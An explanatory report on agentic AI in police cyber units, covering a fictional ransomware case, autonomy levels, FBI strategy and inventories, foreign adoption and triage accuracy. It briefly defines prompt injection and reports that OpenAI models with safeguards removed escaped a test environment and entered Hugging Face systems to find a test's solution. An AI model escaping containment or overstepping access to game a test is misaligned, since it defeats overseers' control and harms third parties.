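# Agentic AI in Police Cyber Units: Uses, Failures and Accountability

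## What does a police cyber unit do, and what would an AI agent add?

A police cyber unit investigates computer intrusions, malicious software (malware), ransomware and online fraud. In the United States, most of this work falls to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Secret Service. The US Department of Justice's *Best Practices for Victim Response and Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2018) describes them as the principal investigators of offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The FBI has a cyber task force in each of its 56 field offices and runs the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), a website where the public reports online crime.

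These units already use a lot of software, from log searches to programs that follow cryptocurrency payments. An AI agent would operate that software in place of an analyst. An agent is a system built on a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that works toward a goal over many steps and chooses its tools as it goes. The FBI committed to adopting such "agentic AI" in its Cyber Strategy of September 2026. How much an agent could add depends on the step of the investigation and on what the law allows anyone to do at that step.

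### A ransomware case from report to arrest

Harrow Valley Hospital in Ohio is fictional, as are the people and companies in its case. On a Monday morning, hospital staff find that ransomware, malware that locks files until the victim pays, has scrambled the records on 300 computers. The attackers demand 12 bitcoin in a note on the screens. The hospital's security manager calls the nearest FBI field office and files a complaint with IC3. The hospital pays the ransom two days later.

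**Triage.** Somebody has to rank the complaint against all the others. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, which is about 2,760 a day. Only 3,611 of them, or roughly ten a day, concerned ransomware, according to SC Media's *Cyber-enabled fraud, ransomware losses spike, FBI reports*. Analysts pass urgent complaints to field offices, where a supervisor decides whether to open an investigation. The FBI's internal rules require some factual basis for suspecting a crime, but no judge takes part. A hospital that telephones will get attention. A dental practice in Texas filed a complaint three weeks earlier about strange sign-ins on its server, and it is still unread near the bottom of the queue.

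**Preservation of evidence.** Investigators copy the hospital's disks and server logs before anyone wipes the machines to restore service. They compute a fingerprint of each copy to prove later that nobody has altered it. The Justice Department's advice to victims stresses logs because they usually show the cause and origin of an incident. If the hospital consents, investigators can copy its own machines without a judge's approval, and the consent form specifies which systems and data they may touch. An investigator can also send a letter that obliges an email or hosting provider to preserve its existing records for 90 days. The letter doesn't need a judge's approval either, but it doesn't let the investigator read the records.

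**Malware analysis.** An analyst runs the ransomware on a sealed-off computer and studies its code with a disassembler, a program that turns machine code into readable instructions. She finds the address of the server that controls the malware, a password for that server, and some code that resembles an older ransomware family. The hospital handed over the file, so she may study it freely. But the FBI would normally need a court's authorisation to log in with the password, because the server is somebody else's machine.

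**Tracing the servers.** The hospital's logs show that the intruder signed in from an IP address in Texas. A prosecutor subpoenas the internet provider, which identifies the customer as the dental practice. The dentists are victims too, because the intruder had hijacked their server and worked through it. The US Department of Justice's Cyber-Digital Task Force explained in its 2018 report that criminals routinely do this because a layer of hijacked machines hides who is in control.

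Police need stronger legal authority to obtain more private data. A subpoena is enough for a customer's name, but stored emails require a warrant. A judge grants a warrant on probable cause, meaning facts that make it reasonable to expect evidence of a crime. Intercepting messages in transit requires a court order under the Wiretap Act, and a separate law covers recording who contacts whom. The control server is in the Netherlands, so the FBI must ask the Dutch authorities for help. The task force listed delays in such assistance among the main obstacles to foreign investigations, along with limited access to evidence and countries that shelter offenders.

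**Tracing the money.** Bitcoin payments appear on a public ledger, so an analyst can follow a ransom through a chain of addresses to an exchange, a company that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money. A subpoena to the exchange yields a customer's name, and a judge's seizure warrant freezes what remains in the account.

**Attribution.** The account belongs to a student in Leeds, who may be the intruder or may have sold his identity papers to the intruder. The investigators also suspect a known ransomware group, whose software the intruder seems to have rented. They weigh the sign-in times, the code and the payments. In the FBI's experience, attribution is strongest when such evidence is combined with intelligence holdings, foreign partners' information, companies' data and victims' reports. Investigators can form a view without permission, but they need it to act on that view. A prosecutor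 decides whether to seek charges, a grand jury must find probable cause to indict, and a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

**Arrest or disruption.** If the evidence against the student holds up, an American judge issues an arrest warrant, British police make the arrest and a British court considers extradition. The group's leader lives in a country that will not extradite him, so the FBI can only use disruption, which means hampering offenders without arresting them. Dutch police can seize the control server under their own law. The FBI can also ask a court to let it remove the malware remotely from other victims' machines.

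### How an agent would work on the case

Suppose the analyst asks an agent to find out how the intruder entered the hospital's network and which machines they reached. The model at the centre of the agent only produces text, so it cannot search anything by itself. The software around it supplies a list of tools and checks the model's output for tool calls, which are requests to use one of those tools, written in a set format.

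The model first requests a search of the copied logs for remote sign-ins from unfamiliar places. The software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. They show three sign-ins, including one from Texas at 3.12 a.m. on a radiology contractor's account. The model then requests all later activity on that account. The results include a file copied to 300 machines, so the model calls the disassembler on it and then searches the FBI's complaint database for the Texas address. That search returns the dental practice's unread complaint. After perhaps forty rounds, the model writes up its findings, or the software stops it at a time or cost limit.

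Older tools could do only part of the same job. A fixed script runs the same searches in the same order on every case, so it would miss the contractor's account unless its author had included a search for contractor accounts. A classifier, which is a model that sorts items into categories, would give the suspicious file a label such as "ransomware, 93 per cent" but would not investigate further. A chatbot can explain a piece of the log that the analyst pastes in, but the analyst has to choose and run the next search.

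The boundaries are less clear in practice. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes most business systems as hybrids, which follow fixed rules for some steps and let a model choose what to do in others. Definitions of an agent commonly include planning and acting independently over several steps. The cyber-security agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand use a similar definition in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), and add that some agents can create other agents to do parts of a task.

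Because of this flexibility, nobody can list in advance everything an agent will do, as a script's author can for a script. Each choice also depends on earlier results, so if the model misreads a time zone in its second search, it may pursue the wrong account for the remaining thirty-eight rounds. The five countries' agencies warn of this kind of spreading error and of prompt injection, in which someone plants text in the material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

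### Four degrees of autonomy

Engineers graded the independence of machines long before language models. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled work under the sea. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user, from operator to mere observer, and IMDA uses four. For police work a simple version is enough, based on when a person can still prevent an act:

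- The agent suggests, and a person carries out the act.
- The agent acts after a person has approved the specific act.
- The agent acts while a person watches and can stop it.
- The agent acts alone, and people see the result afterwards.

An agent's autonomy is separate from what it can access. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator, so it has high autonomy and very little power to affect anything. In the hospital case, an agent confined to copied logs could safely work through the night. An agent that holds the password to the control server is a hazard even if it has to ask before each step, because a single careless approval would let it enter a machine in another country. IMDA similarly distinguishes permission to read data from permission to change it.

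The table places each step of the case on the scale according to whether anyone can undo a mistake and whether the law reserves the decision for a particular person. These placements describe a cautious design rather than any agency's practice.

| Step | What the agent could do | Degree of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Rank complaints and link related ones | Acts while a person can stop it |
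| Preservation | Copy the hospital's disks and logs | Acts after approval |
| Malware analysis | Study a copy on a sealed-off computer | Acts alone |
| Tracing servers | Search data the police already hold | Acts alone |
| Tracing servers | Draft subpoenas and warrant applications | Suggests |
| Tracing money | Follow payments on the public ledger | Acts alone |
| Tracing money | Propose accounts to freeze | Suggests |
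| Attribution | Set out evidence for and against each suspect | Suggests |
| Arrest | Assemble the file for the prosecutor | Suggests |
| Disruption | Carry out a technical step that a court has authorised | Acts after approval |

Triage is the hardest task to match to a level of autonomy. The agent could arguably act alone, since ranking a complaint changes nothing on anyone's computer. But a low-ranked complaint may never reach a person, as happened to the dentists, and staff will not find such false negatives unless they regularly read a sample of the low-ranked complaints. Attribution is easier to match, since Feng and colleagues consider their lowest level well suited to high-stakes expert work, where a lack of human involvement could have legal consequences.

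The FBI has promised "human review and legal controls" for AI-assisted work. Having a person approve every act would meet that promise, but having someone read a summary the next day might meet it too, even though the two would be very different for the dentists in Texas.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, because a developer can make even a very capable agent ask before every step. This holds only while the agent stays within the limits of its design. In a July 2026 notice, the Australian Signals Directorate described a test in which OpenAI's models, with their usual safeguards switched off, broke out of their testing environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, looking for the solution to a test. Offenders have also chosen to give agents long stretches of work. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* recounts the AI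 company Anthropic's assessment that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to automate 80 to 90 per cent of a campaign against about thirty targets. People still did the rest, which fits the observation in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) that most agents are not fully autonomous.

### Why policing differs from defending a company's network

Harrow Valley's own security team could run much the same agent on much the same logs. A company may monitor its own network because the Wiretap Act has an exception for communications providers protecting their "rights or property", and Congress widened the authority to monitor in 2015. If the agent wrongly cuts off a laptop, the company bears the consequences and reconnects it.

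The company may act only within its own network. It may not "hack back" at an intruder, because doing so can breach the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as the law firm Alston & Bird noted in its summary of the Justice Department's guidance. The firm added that the attacking machine often belongs to somebody else. If the hospital had retaliated, it would have hit the dental practice. Police can get a court's permission to access machines that the hospital may not, so a police AI agent may work on machines whose owners did not choose it and may not know it is there.

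This makes the official advice on agents awkward for police. The five countries' agencies tell organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Searching the public ledger might qualify, but handling patient records or a suspect's messages plainly does not. The Australian notice of July 2026 also recommends that people be able to reverse an agent's actions where necessary. A unit can reverse an account freeze, but not the time a wrongly arrested student has spent in a cell.

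Suspects also have rights against the state that an intruder does not have against a company defending its network. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires a warrant to describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized. If an agent with permission to search one mailbox opens another, a court may exclude what it finds. The FBI says it limits its collection strictly to the crime and uses the least intrusive method feasible. An agent working for the FBI would have to follow the same limits at every tool call. Prosecutors must also give the defence evidence that favours the accused. In the Leeds case, that could include a lead pointing to another person that the agent found in round 12 and dropped in round 13.

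The standard of proof is also different. The hospital's security team can block the dental practice's address on a hunch and unblock it the next day. A prosecutor who relies on the same finding has to produce the logs, show that nobody altered them, and usually call a witness who can explain how the agent reached its conclusion from them.

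## Which agencies have adopted these tools, and for what?

The FBI has committed to AI agents, but the AI it says it already uses consists of simpler tools. Police in Singapore, the United Kingdom and Australia have new cyber units, new funding and some working AI, but they haven't publicly described using an agent on a cyber case either.

### From the White House to the FBI

The American commitment to agentic AI began with a sentence in *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, which the White House published on 6 March 2026. The administration promised to rapidly "adopt and promote agentic AI in ways that securely scale network defense and ...". It named no agency, budget or date for this, and left action and resources to later policy documents.

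Observers disagreed about how new this was. Just Security read the sentence as a sign that US policy now treats autonomous agents as tools for both defence and offensive disruption. The Congressional Research Service noted in *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) that each of the strategy's six pillars mirrors earlier government policy. Both can be right, since a pillar that mirrors earlier policy can still contain a new promise about agents.

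The FBI followed on 9 September with its own strategy, which applies the President's to the bureau's work. It was the FBI's first unclassified cyber strategy, according to a note by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq (2026). The FBI copied the White House sentence with small changes, writing that it will "rapidly adopt agentic AI in ways that securely scale defense and disruption". It dropped the words "and promote", presumably because it would be using agents rather than encouraging others to. It also dropped "network", which may only be editing, but the FBI's disruption work goes beyond networks and includes seizing money.

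The White House also wanted AI tools to "detect, divert, and deceive threat actors". A decoy server that wastes an intruder's time would be one example. The FBI adopted this goal too, but added "where operationally appropriate".

### What the FBI has promised

The FBI set out its plans for AI in objective 4.4, the last in the strategy. It lists seven tasks for "AI-enabled tools", most of which would have come up in the Harrow Valley case:

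- Triage large datasets, such as the hospital's logs and copied disks.
- Bring out relationships, such as the link between the hospital's intruder and the dental practice's unread complaint.
- Speed up malware analysis.
- Decide which victims to notify first. The FBI often learns of an intrusion before the victim does, so it might have warned the dentists.
- Map the offenders' infrastructure, such as the control server in the Netherlands and any others that the group rents.
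- Support attribution, for example by comparing the student's sign-in times with the known group's habits.
- Find patterns that no human analyst could process fast enough.

The FBI didn't say that agents would do any of the seven tasks. "AI-enabled tools" could mean anything from a classifier to an agent, and the promise about agentic AI is in a separate sentence about defence and disruption. A classifier can rank victims to decide whom to notify first, but an agent would be more useful for mapping infrastructure, which takes a chain of searches, each based on the results of the last.

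Two other promises in the strategy involve automation. The FBI wants to share indicators (technical traces of an intrusion, such as an internet address or a file fingerprint) with companies automatically, cutting the delay from days to hours and then to minutes. It also wants better tools for processing complaints to IC3. Neither promise requires an agent. For example, a fixed script can send a list of addresses to a power company. The FBI's hacking programme for investigators comes under a different objective, which doesn't mention AI.

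The FBI's assurance about oversight is a single sentence, which says that AI-enabled tools will help to triage, correlate, prioritise and accelerate "work that remains under human review and legal controls". Those four verbs fit analysis better than action, and the FBI did not repeat the assurance for disruption or deception, where a mistake could affect other people's machines. Mayer Brown's lawyers still read the sentence as covering agents, which is probably what the FBI meant, but the wording is ambiguous. The FBI also promised safeguards for civil liberties, accuracy and operational security, but did not specify any.

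Because of these plans, Mayer Brown's Mondaq note already advises companies hit by cyber incidents to consider that the FBI may process their data with AI systems that are still evolving, and to account for this when assessing legal privilege and data protection. Harrow Valley's lawyers would want to raise this before the hospital signs a consent form covering patient records.

### What the FBI already uses

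The Justice Department publishes an inventory of its AI each year. The FBI listed 19 uses in the 2024 edition and 50 in the January 2026 edition, including 27 that supported law enforcement, as FedScoop reported in *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* (2026). A listed use may not be a working system, since only 188 of the whole department's 315 entries were active, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*.

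By August 2026 the number had grown again. Katie Noyes, the FBI's chief AI officer, told a conference that the bureau had "139 approved use cases". FedScoop's headline, *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026), goes further than her statement, because approval can come well before use. Noyes did not describe the new uses, but an FBI spokesperson said they would appear in the next inventory. FedScoop also reported that the FBI had not completed the required risk checks on any of the nine deployed uses that the January inventory classed as high-impact.

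Officials have said most about tools that handle tips from the public. The FBI's National Threat Operations Center in West Virginia receives about 4,300 calls and electronic tips a day, the bureau told The Washington Times (2024). This is the FBI's general tip line, which also takes warnings of school shootings and is separate from IC3. The US Department of Justice has said the AI in its Threat Intake Processing System is used to identify and prioritise tips that need action. Documents examined by FedScoop suggest the FBI was looking at the tool in 2019 and 2020 and came back to it later.

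FBI director Kash Patel described the current process in a May 2026 opinion article, which the Washington Examiner summarised in *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026). AI tools transcribe each call, draft a summary and compare it with other open threats in the database. Every tip also receives a "lead value", which brings the most threatening calls to the examiners' attention. Patel claimed that AI "had no role" at the FBI when he arrived, but the 2024 inventory already listed 19 uses.

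Patel's account also differs from an earlier one on whether a person or the software reviews tips first, which matters for oversight. In June 2024 Cynthia Kaiser, then a deputy assistant director of the cyber division, said that the FBI ran language-processing software over tips after a person had already looked at them. Software used after human review can only catch what the person missed. If it scores tips before anyone reads them, it can also push an urgent one down the queue, as happened to the dentists' complaint. Kaiser and Patel may have been describing different tools, so the difference doesn't prove that the FBI changed the order.

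Log analysis is closer to the work of a cyber unit. Brett Leatherman, who heads the FBI's Cyber Division, spoke at an industry event about expanding "defensive AI", which monitors network behaviour, flags anomalies and predicts an intruder's next move from past behaviour. GovCIO Media & Research quoted him in *FBI Scales Defensive AI to Strengthen Cybersecurity Operations* as saying that staff can't go on "looking through logs manually". His remark is an argument for the tools and doesn't show how many investigators have them.

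The FBI has also invited bids for AI hardware under a contract worth up to $88 million, according to *FBI Releases Four-Pillar Cyber Strategy* (Edwards, 2026). Noyes said the bureau designs its uses of AI so that it can swap one model for another as the market changes.

### Which of these are agents?

The tip-scoring tool is almost certainly ordinary machine learning. The US Department of Justice called it "Complaint lead value probability" in an older inventory, and classifiers produce probabilities. The log tools that Leatherman described also sound like ordinary machine learning, since flagging an anomaly doesn't involve choosing what to do next.

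The transcripts and summaries probably come from generative AI, the kind of model that agents are built on. But in Patel's account, the system always transcribes, summarises, compares and scores in that order. A model that fills in one step of a fixed sequence isn't an agent, although a developer could turn the sequence into one by letting the model decide which databases to search. Patel also credits an "Enterprise AI assistant" with large savings on contracts, but it isn't clear from his description whether this is a chatbot or an agent.

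The inventory is of limited help here. Biometric Update, in *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up*, sorted the FBI's 50 entries into classic machine learning, computer vision and generative AI. Its account doesn't mention agents, and neither do FedScoop's two articles. But an agent could easily be present without showing up:

- OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House budget office, lets agencies report commercial off-the-shelf AI in consolidated form. An agent that came as part of a commercial product might never get its own entry.
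- The Justice Department withholds some details as sensitive to law enforcement, as it explained in the notes to its *AI Inventory* for 2024. It told readers of the 2025 edition that the list was incomplete, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.
- Unnamed vendors built the systems behind all but one of the FBI's nine high-impact uses, so outsiders can't look up the products.
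- Many descriptions are very short. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution complained to FedScoop about entries along the lines of "search tool, chatbot, data outlier detection".

The inventory's deployment dates are also doubtful. The three entries clearly labelled as facial recognition are dated 2025, although news reports had said years earlier that the FBI had the technology. Other tools may also be listed late, so the absence of AI agents from the inventory in January 2026 is weak evidence that the FBI had none.

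### Singapore, the United Kingdom and Australia

Singapore's police come closest to describing AI that helps disrupt crime. They combined their scam and cybercrime units into a Cyber Command, which opened on 3 July 2026. The Singapore Police Force's *SPF Forms New Cyber Command* (2026) doesn't mention AI, but it describes the National Scams List, a platform that automatically reports suspicious bank accounts and phone lines to partners such as banks. The banks can then suspend an account before the money moves.

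In September, Javier Lau, an officer who works on taking down fraudulent websites, told CNA for its article *Scammers are using AI to commit crimes at speed* that his team uses "AI and machine learning" to disrupt phishing sites as fast as scammers create them. He didn't say whether the software only finds the sites or also sends the takedown requests, so it is unclear how autonomous it is. A colleague built a tool to identify offenders when they try to move cryptocurrency through a mixer, a service that hides where coins came from. Officers also said that some jobs now take minutes instead of hours, but Lau credited this to sitting in the same office as his colleagues.

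In June 2026 the British government launched PoliceAI, a national centre with £75 million over three years to test AI and spread it across the police forces of England and Wales. Pilots in up to ten forces will run through 2026–27, helping officers to triage and summarise digital evidence and to disclose to the defence the material it is entitled to see. The government plans to extend the pilots to every force in 2027. The Home Office's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* doesn't mention agents, but it promises independent tests for accuracy and bias, and a public registry of the AI tools that police use, with a first version due by autumn 2026. If the entries are detailed enough, the registry could be more informative than the FBI's inventory.

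PoliceAI serves policing in general. The British plan closest to a cyber unit is the Online Crime Centre, which the National Crime Agency (NCA) announced in March 2026 as part of a new fraud strategy. The NCA will lead it with the Home Office, and the partners include City of London Police and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Banks, telecoms firms and technology companies will share data there. The NCA expects the centre to "adopt and apply emerging technologies", which could include agents, though the phrase doesn't name any specific technology.

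The Australian Federal Police launched an AI strategy for 2026–28 in September 2026. The force uses AI for transcription, translation, reading text in images, recognising objects and 3D mapping, and makes limited use of a large language model, according to APS AI Tracker's *Australian Federal Police* (2026). That website uses a language model to help summarise agencies' official statements, so its wording isn't the force's own. The force requires a person to review machine-produced material before anyone uses it in an operational decision, and keeps an individual officer responsible for each decision. This requirement is more specific than the FBI's "human review" because it sets when the review must happen. But the force refuses to publish details of how it uses AI, to protect sensitive capabilities.

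The table applies the four degrees of autonomy where the public descriptions allow it.

| Agency | Tool | Task | Autonomy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Tip scoring | Rank calls and tips from the public | Suggests | In use |
| FBI | Transcripts and summaries | Prepare tips for examiners | Suggests | In use, according to Patel |
| FBI | "Defensive AI" | Flag unusual network behaviour | Suggests, as far as is known | In use, extent unknown |
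| FBI | "AI-enabled tools" | The seven tasks of objective 4.4 | "Human review", not defined | Announced |
| FBI | Agentic AI | "Defense and disruption" | Not disclosed | Announced |
| Singapore Police Force | AI against phishing sites | Find and disrupt fraudulent websites | Not disclosed | In use |
| Singapore Police Force | National Scams List | Pass suspicious accounts to banks | Shares automatically, banks suspend | Announced July 2026 |
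| PoliceAI (UK) | Evidence tools | Triage, disclose and summarise | Not disclosed | Pilots in 2026–27 |
| National Crime Agency (UK) | "Emerging technologies" | Detect and disrupt online crime | Not disclosed | Planned in March 2026 |
| Australian Federal Police | Large language model | Process large volumes of data | Suggests | Limited use |

### The case for adoption

Police have more material than they can read. IC3 takes in about a million complaints a year, and the FBI's tip line adds well over a million calls and messages. Individual cases have grown too. The Australian Federal Police's technology manager, Benjamin Lamont, said in late 2024 that an investigation typically involved 40 terabytes of data, according to GMX's *Australian Federal Police has ‘no choice’ over embracing AI*. These volumes are a strong argument for software that sorts and searches, but a weaker one for agents,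 because a classifier can rank a million complaints without planning anything.

Attackers' speed is a better reason to want agents, because if an intruder can get through a network in an afternoon, investigators who need a week to read the logs will always arrive after the damage. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that two AI models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, could complete simulated network intrusions without human help. Jason Bilnoski, a deputy assistant director in the FBI's cyber division, said in September that AI was "taking actors to the next level" and that he expected worse to come (CyberScoop, *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*).

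But Bilnoski also said that the basic precautions that would have stopped yesterday's attacks will stop those of the next 18 months. On that view, Harrow Valley would gain more from stronger sign-in checks than from an AI agent at the FBI. Legal steps also cause much of the delay in an investigation. An AI agent might find the control server in four minutes, but the FBI would still have to wait for the Dutch authorities. Speed helps most when stolen money is being transferred. Singapore's officers told CNA that the funds may already be overseas by the time a victim reports a scam, and IC3 has a team that works with banks to freeze fraudulent transfers. If an AI agent spotted a complaint about one of these transfers within minutes, the team would have a better chance of saving the money.

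Police forces are also short of specialists. Leatherman argued that the FBI has "no way" to scale up its defensive operations without meaningful use of AI, especially given the shortage of technical talent. He presents AI as an addition to the workforce, not a replacement. But the shortage also limits what AI can do for the bureau, because someone must understand an AI agent's findings well enough to reject the bad ones. GovCIO Media & Research likewise noted in its report of his speech that the tools need a technically literate workforce.

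### Why the FBI has moved slowly

In December 2024, auditors at the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General judged the FBI to be in the "early stages of AI integration". The FBI already had an AI policy, an ethics council and an AI inventory, but it gave the auditors several reasons for not having gone further.

Vendors may build AI into the software they sell to the FBI, and the bureau told auditors that it usually lacks the technical details to verify what such features do, according to Biometric Update. AI agents would make verification harder. A vendor could update a log-search program so that it starts choosing its own searches, and investigators might not realise that the tool they had approved now works differently.

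The FBI also warned that changing government policy could create a backlog of AI approvals. The 139 approved uses suggest that approvals have since sped up, although Noyes did not say how many uses were still waiting.

Some of the FBI's delay came from outside the bureau. Congress had set 15 requirements on AI and other emerging technologies for the FBI and the intelligence office of the Drug Enforcement Administration. The two agencies could not complete ten of them until the Director of National Intelligence's office acted, according to DOJ OIG (2024). The FBI had met three of the other five, but it still owed Congress a report on its AI work and had not yet authorized its purchasing officials to use a more flexible kind of contract.

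Cost, evidence requirements and testing also limit the FBI's use of AI. Noyes told the August conference that AI prices were "a little steep" for the FBI, which buys access to models through its cloud providers partly for that reason. An agent could cost more because it calls the model at every step, and the hospital search alone took about forty steps. Leatherman insists that any AI platform must preserve the chain of custody, the record of who handled a piece of evidence and when. Each use must also pass a review board that tests it in several environments. Noyes said some uses come through with more trust, while others go "back to the drawing board because it's just not ready".

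## How well can agents triage reports and analyse malware?

Language models read complaints and computer code much faster than people do. Police and vendors have made striking claims about the time this saves, but accuracy figures are much rarer. The FBI and Bedfordshire Police have both described faster investigations without saying how often their software missed something important. For malware analysis, some of the most useful accuracy figures come from a company that tested its own agent.

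### How an agent sorts reports

Three weeks before the attack on Harrow Valley, the dental practice in Texas filed a complaint about strange sign-ins. An agent triaging that complaint would first extract facts that software can search for, such as dates and the internet addresses behind the sign-ins. It would then enrich the complaint, which means adding information from elsewhere. For example, it might look up each address in earlier complaints and in lists of known malicious servers. Next it would group the complaint with any others that share an address, a bitcoin wallet or a phone number, so that forty victims of one gang reach an investigator as a single case. Finally it would rank the case by urgency, placing it high if somebody was in danger or if a bank could still stop a payment.

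A simple classifier ranks a complaint by its wording alone. It would score "strange sign-ins" low, because many people report similar things and most have lost nothing. An agent could discover that one of the addresses had already turned up in another intrusion, and move the dentists up the queue. But three weeks before the attack there may have been nothing to discover. Their complaint became useful on the Monday when the ransomware struck the hospital, so an agent would help most if it went back over old complaints whenever a new one arrived. That would take a lot of computing, because each new complaint would set off searches through all the old ones. IC3's intake rose by 17 per cent in 2025, from 859,532 complaints the year before, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* (2026).

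Grouping reports can also hide urgent ones. Thousands of unrelated people may share an internet address if they use the same privacy service. If an agent treats every report linked to that address as one case, it may put an urgent report among routine ones and leave it out of the summary.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a cyber unit receives 1,000,000 reports a year, of which 1 per cent are urgent. Its triage tool catches 95 per cent of the urgent reports and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest.

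| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Not urgent | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 59,000 | 941,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,500 of the 59,000 flags, or about 16 per cent, are right. This share is the tool's precision. Its recall, the share of urgent reports that it catches, is 95 per cent. Precision is low because non-urgent reports outnumber urgent ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. If the tool wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the non-urgent reports, about half of its flags would still be wrong.

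People use "false-positive rate" both for the share of harmless reports that a tool flags (5 per cent in the example) and for the share of its flags that are wrong (84 per cent). The technology news site VentureBeat wrote that older security-monitoring systems burden analysts with "up to 40% false-positive rates", which could mean either. The unit in the example would get 396,000 false alarms if the tool flagged 40 per cent of harmless reports, but only about 6,300 if 40 per cent of its flags were wrong.

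The tool is still worth having because about one in six of the reports it flags is urgent, compared with one in a hundred of all reports. At five minutes a report, staff would need about 4,900 hours to read the flagged reports and more than 83,000 hours to read the full million.

Some kinds of urgent report are even rarer. Ransomware accounted for 3,611 of the complaints IC3 received in 2025, or about 0.36 per cent. A tool with the same error rates would find 3,430 of them, miss 181 and raise about 50,000 false alarms, so only 6 per cent of its flags would be right. It should do better in practice, because ransomware victims usually recognise the attack and say so. Fraud victims, by contrast, may not realise that a bank could still recover their money. IC3's Recovery Asset Team handled 3,900 such incidents in 2025 and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that thieves tried to take, according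 to Security Point Break (2026), a cybersecurity news site. That 58 per cent success rate covers only the cases that reached the team.

Missing the 500 reports does the agency very little harm, but it hurts the people who filed them and the offender's next victims. When the dentists' complaint went unread, the intruder kept access to their server and went on to attack a hospital. False alarms waste the agency's staff time, so managers hear about them within days and have a reason to make the tool less sensitive, which would make it miss more reports.

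Reading a sample of the unflagged reports would help staff find urgent ones the tool missed, but the sample has to be large. The 941,000 unflagged reports contain 500 urgent ones, or one in 1,882. A supervisor who read 1,000 at random would have a 59 per cent chance of finding no urgent reports, and might conclude that the tool misses nothing. To find ten misses, staff would have to read about 19,000 reports. Without such a sample, an agency learns of a miss only by accident, for instance when the victim writes again or a later case leads back to the old complaint.

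Hits are much easier to count than misses. In *We brought the FBI out of the past*, Patel credited a new tool with detecting 34 people with altered fingerprints in 2025, but that count does not show how many altered prints the tool missed.

### The FBI's tip line

FBI deputy director Christopher Raia has claimed that AI cut the time between receiving a tip and acting on it from weeks to hours or even minutes (CBS News, *FBI using AI to zero in on threats faster, deputy director says*, 2026). He gave no figures to support this, but cited the case of a North Carolina man who had threatened to shoot children at a preschool. Patel appears to have used the same case to show the value of AI in handling tips.

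According to *Carteret County Man Arrested After Threatening to “Shoot Up” Black Children* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of North Carolina, 2025), the man posted his threats on YouTube on 26 and 27 August 2025. Google notified the FBI's tip centre on 31 August, and officers arrested him the next day. Most of the delay therefore came before the FBI had the tip, when its AI could not have helped. The man pleaded guilty and was sentenced to two years in prison. The office's sentencing announcement, *Newport Man Sentenced to 2 Years* (2026), says the FBI identified and arrested him immediately upon learning of the threat.

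Neither announcement mentions AI, but it may still have been used, since prosecutors have little reason to describe how the FBI sorts its tips. Any examiner who read a message from Google about a threat to murder children would have put it at the top, so at best AI got the tip to an examiner some hours sooner. To support Raia's claim, the FBI would need to compare its response times for similar tips before and after it introduced the software, including tips that are easy to overlook. It would also need to give the dates of the earlier period, because it already had a tip-scoring tool in 2023.

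The 2023 description of that tool, which FedScoop obtained, shows where it could miss leads. The software estimates the probability that a tip has "lead value", for instance that it contains a threat to life or that staff would refer it to another agency. A call with a low score has to wait, but a low score could keep a social media post from being reviewed at all, because the FBI forwarded only posts that scored above a set threshold.

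FBI official Todd Hemmen said in July 2026 that the bureau uses AI for triage "with a human in the loop to review everything that's being done", as quoted in FedScoop's *FBI sees Anthropic’s Mythos as a law enforcement challenge*. The FBI may have dropped the threshold since 2023, or Hemmen may have meant that people review everything the software passes to them. If the threshold still applies, nobody at the FBI reads the posts below it.

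"Lead value" also partly measures what staff do with a tip. If the FBI trained the software on past decisions, as the definition suggests, the software will have learned the examiners' mistakes along with their skill. Suppose that examiners used to dismiss complaints about strange sign-ins. The tool would give the dentists' complaint a low score, so an examiner would be less likely to read it, and the FBI would gain no new example to correct the pattern. An outside evaluation could reveal such a bias. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, appears to have reviewed the system, but it did not answer FedScoop's questions.

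A British study came closer to a controlled test. The Forensic Capability Network, a national body for police forensic science, spent 12 months with the University of Warwick testing whether AI could find threatening and abusive messages. It could do so accurately and up to 21 times faster than people, according to the network's *Quality Matters hits 100th edition* (2025), though 21 times was the best result rather than the typical one. The researchers used dummy messages, so they knew the right answers and could count misses. But real phones contain private jokes, slang and several languages, so a tool may do worse on them. Police have good reason to want faster searches because about 25,000 devices were waiting for examination in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

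### Bedfordshire's cash-machine gang

Bedfordshire Police have a more detailed success story. They lead Project Nectar, a pilot that uses software from the American company Palantir to join up police databases and analyse their contents. The force used the software to investigate a gang that stole £700,000 from cash machines at 51 locations in 2024. The gang's phones reportedly held 1.4 terabytes of data.

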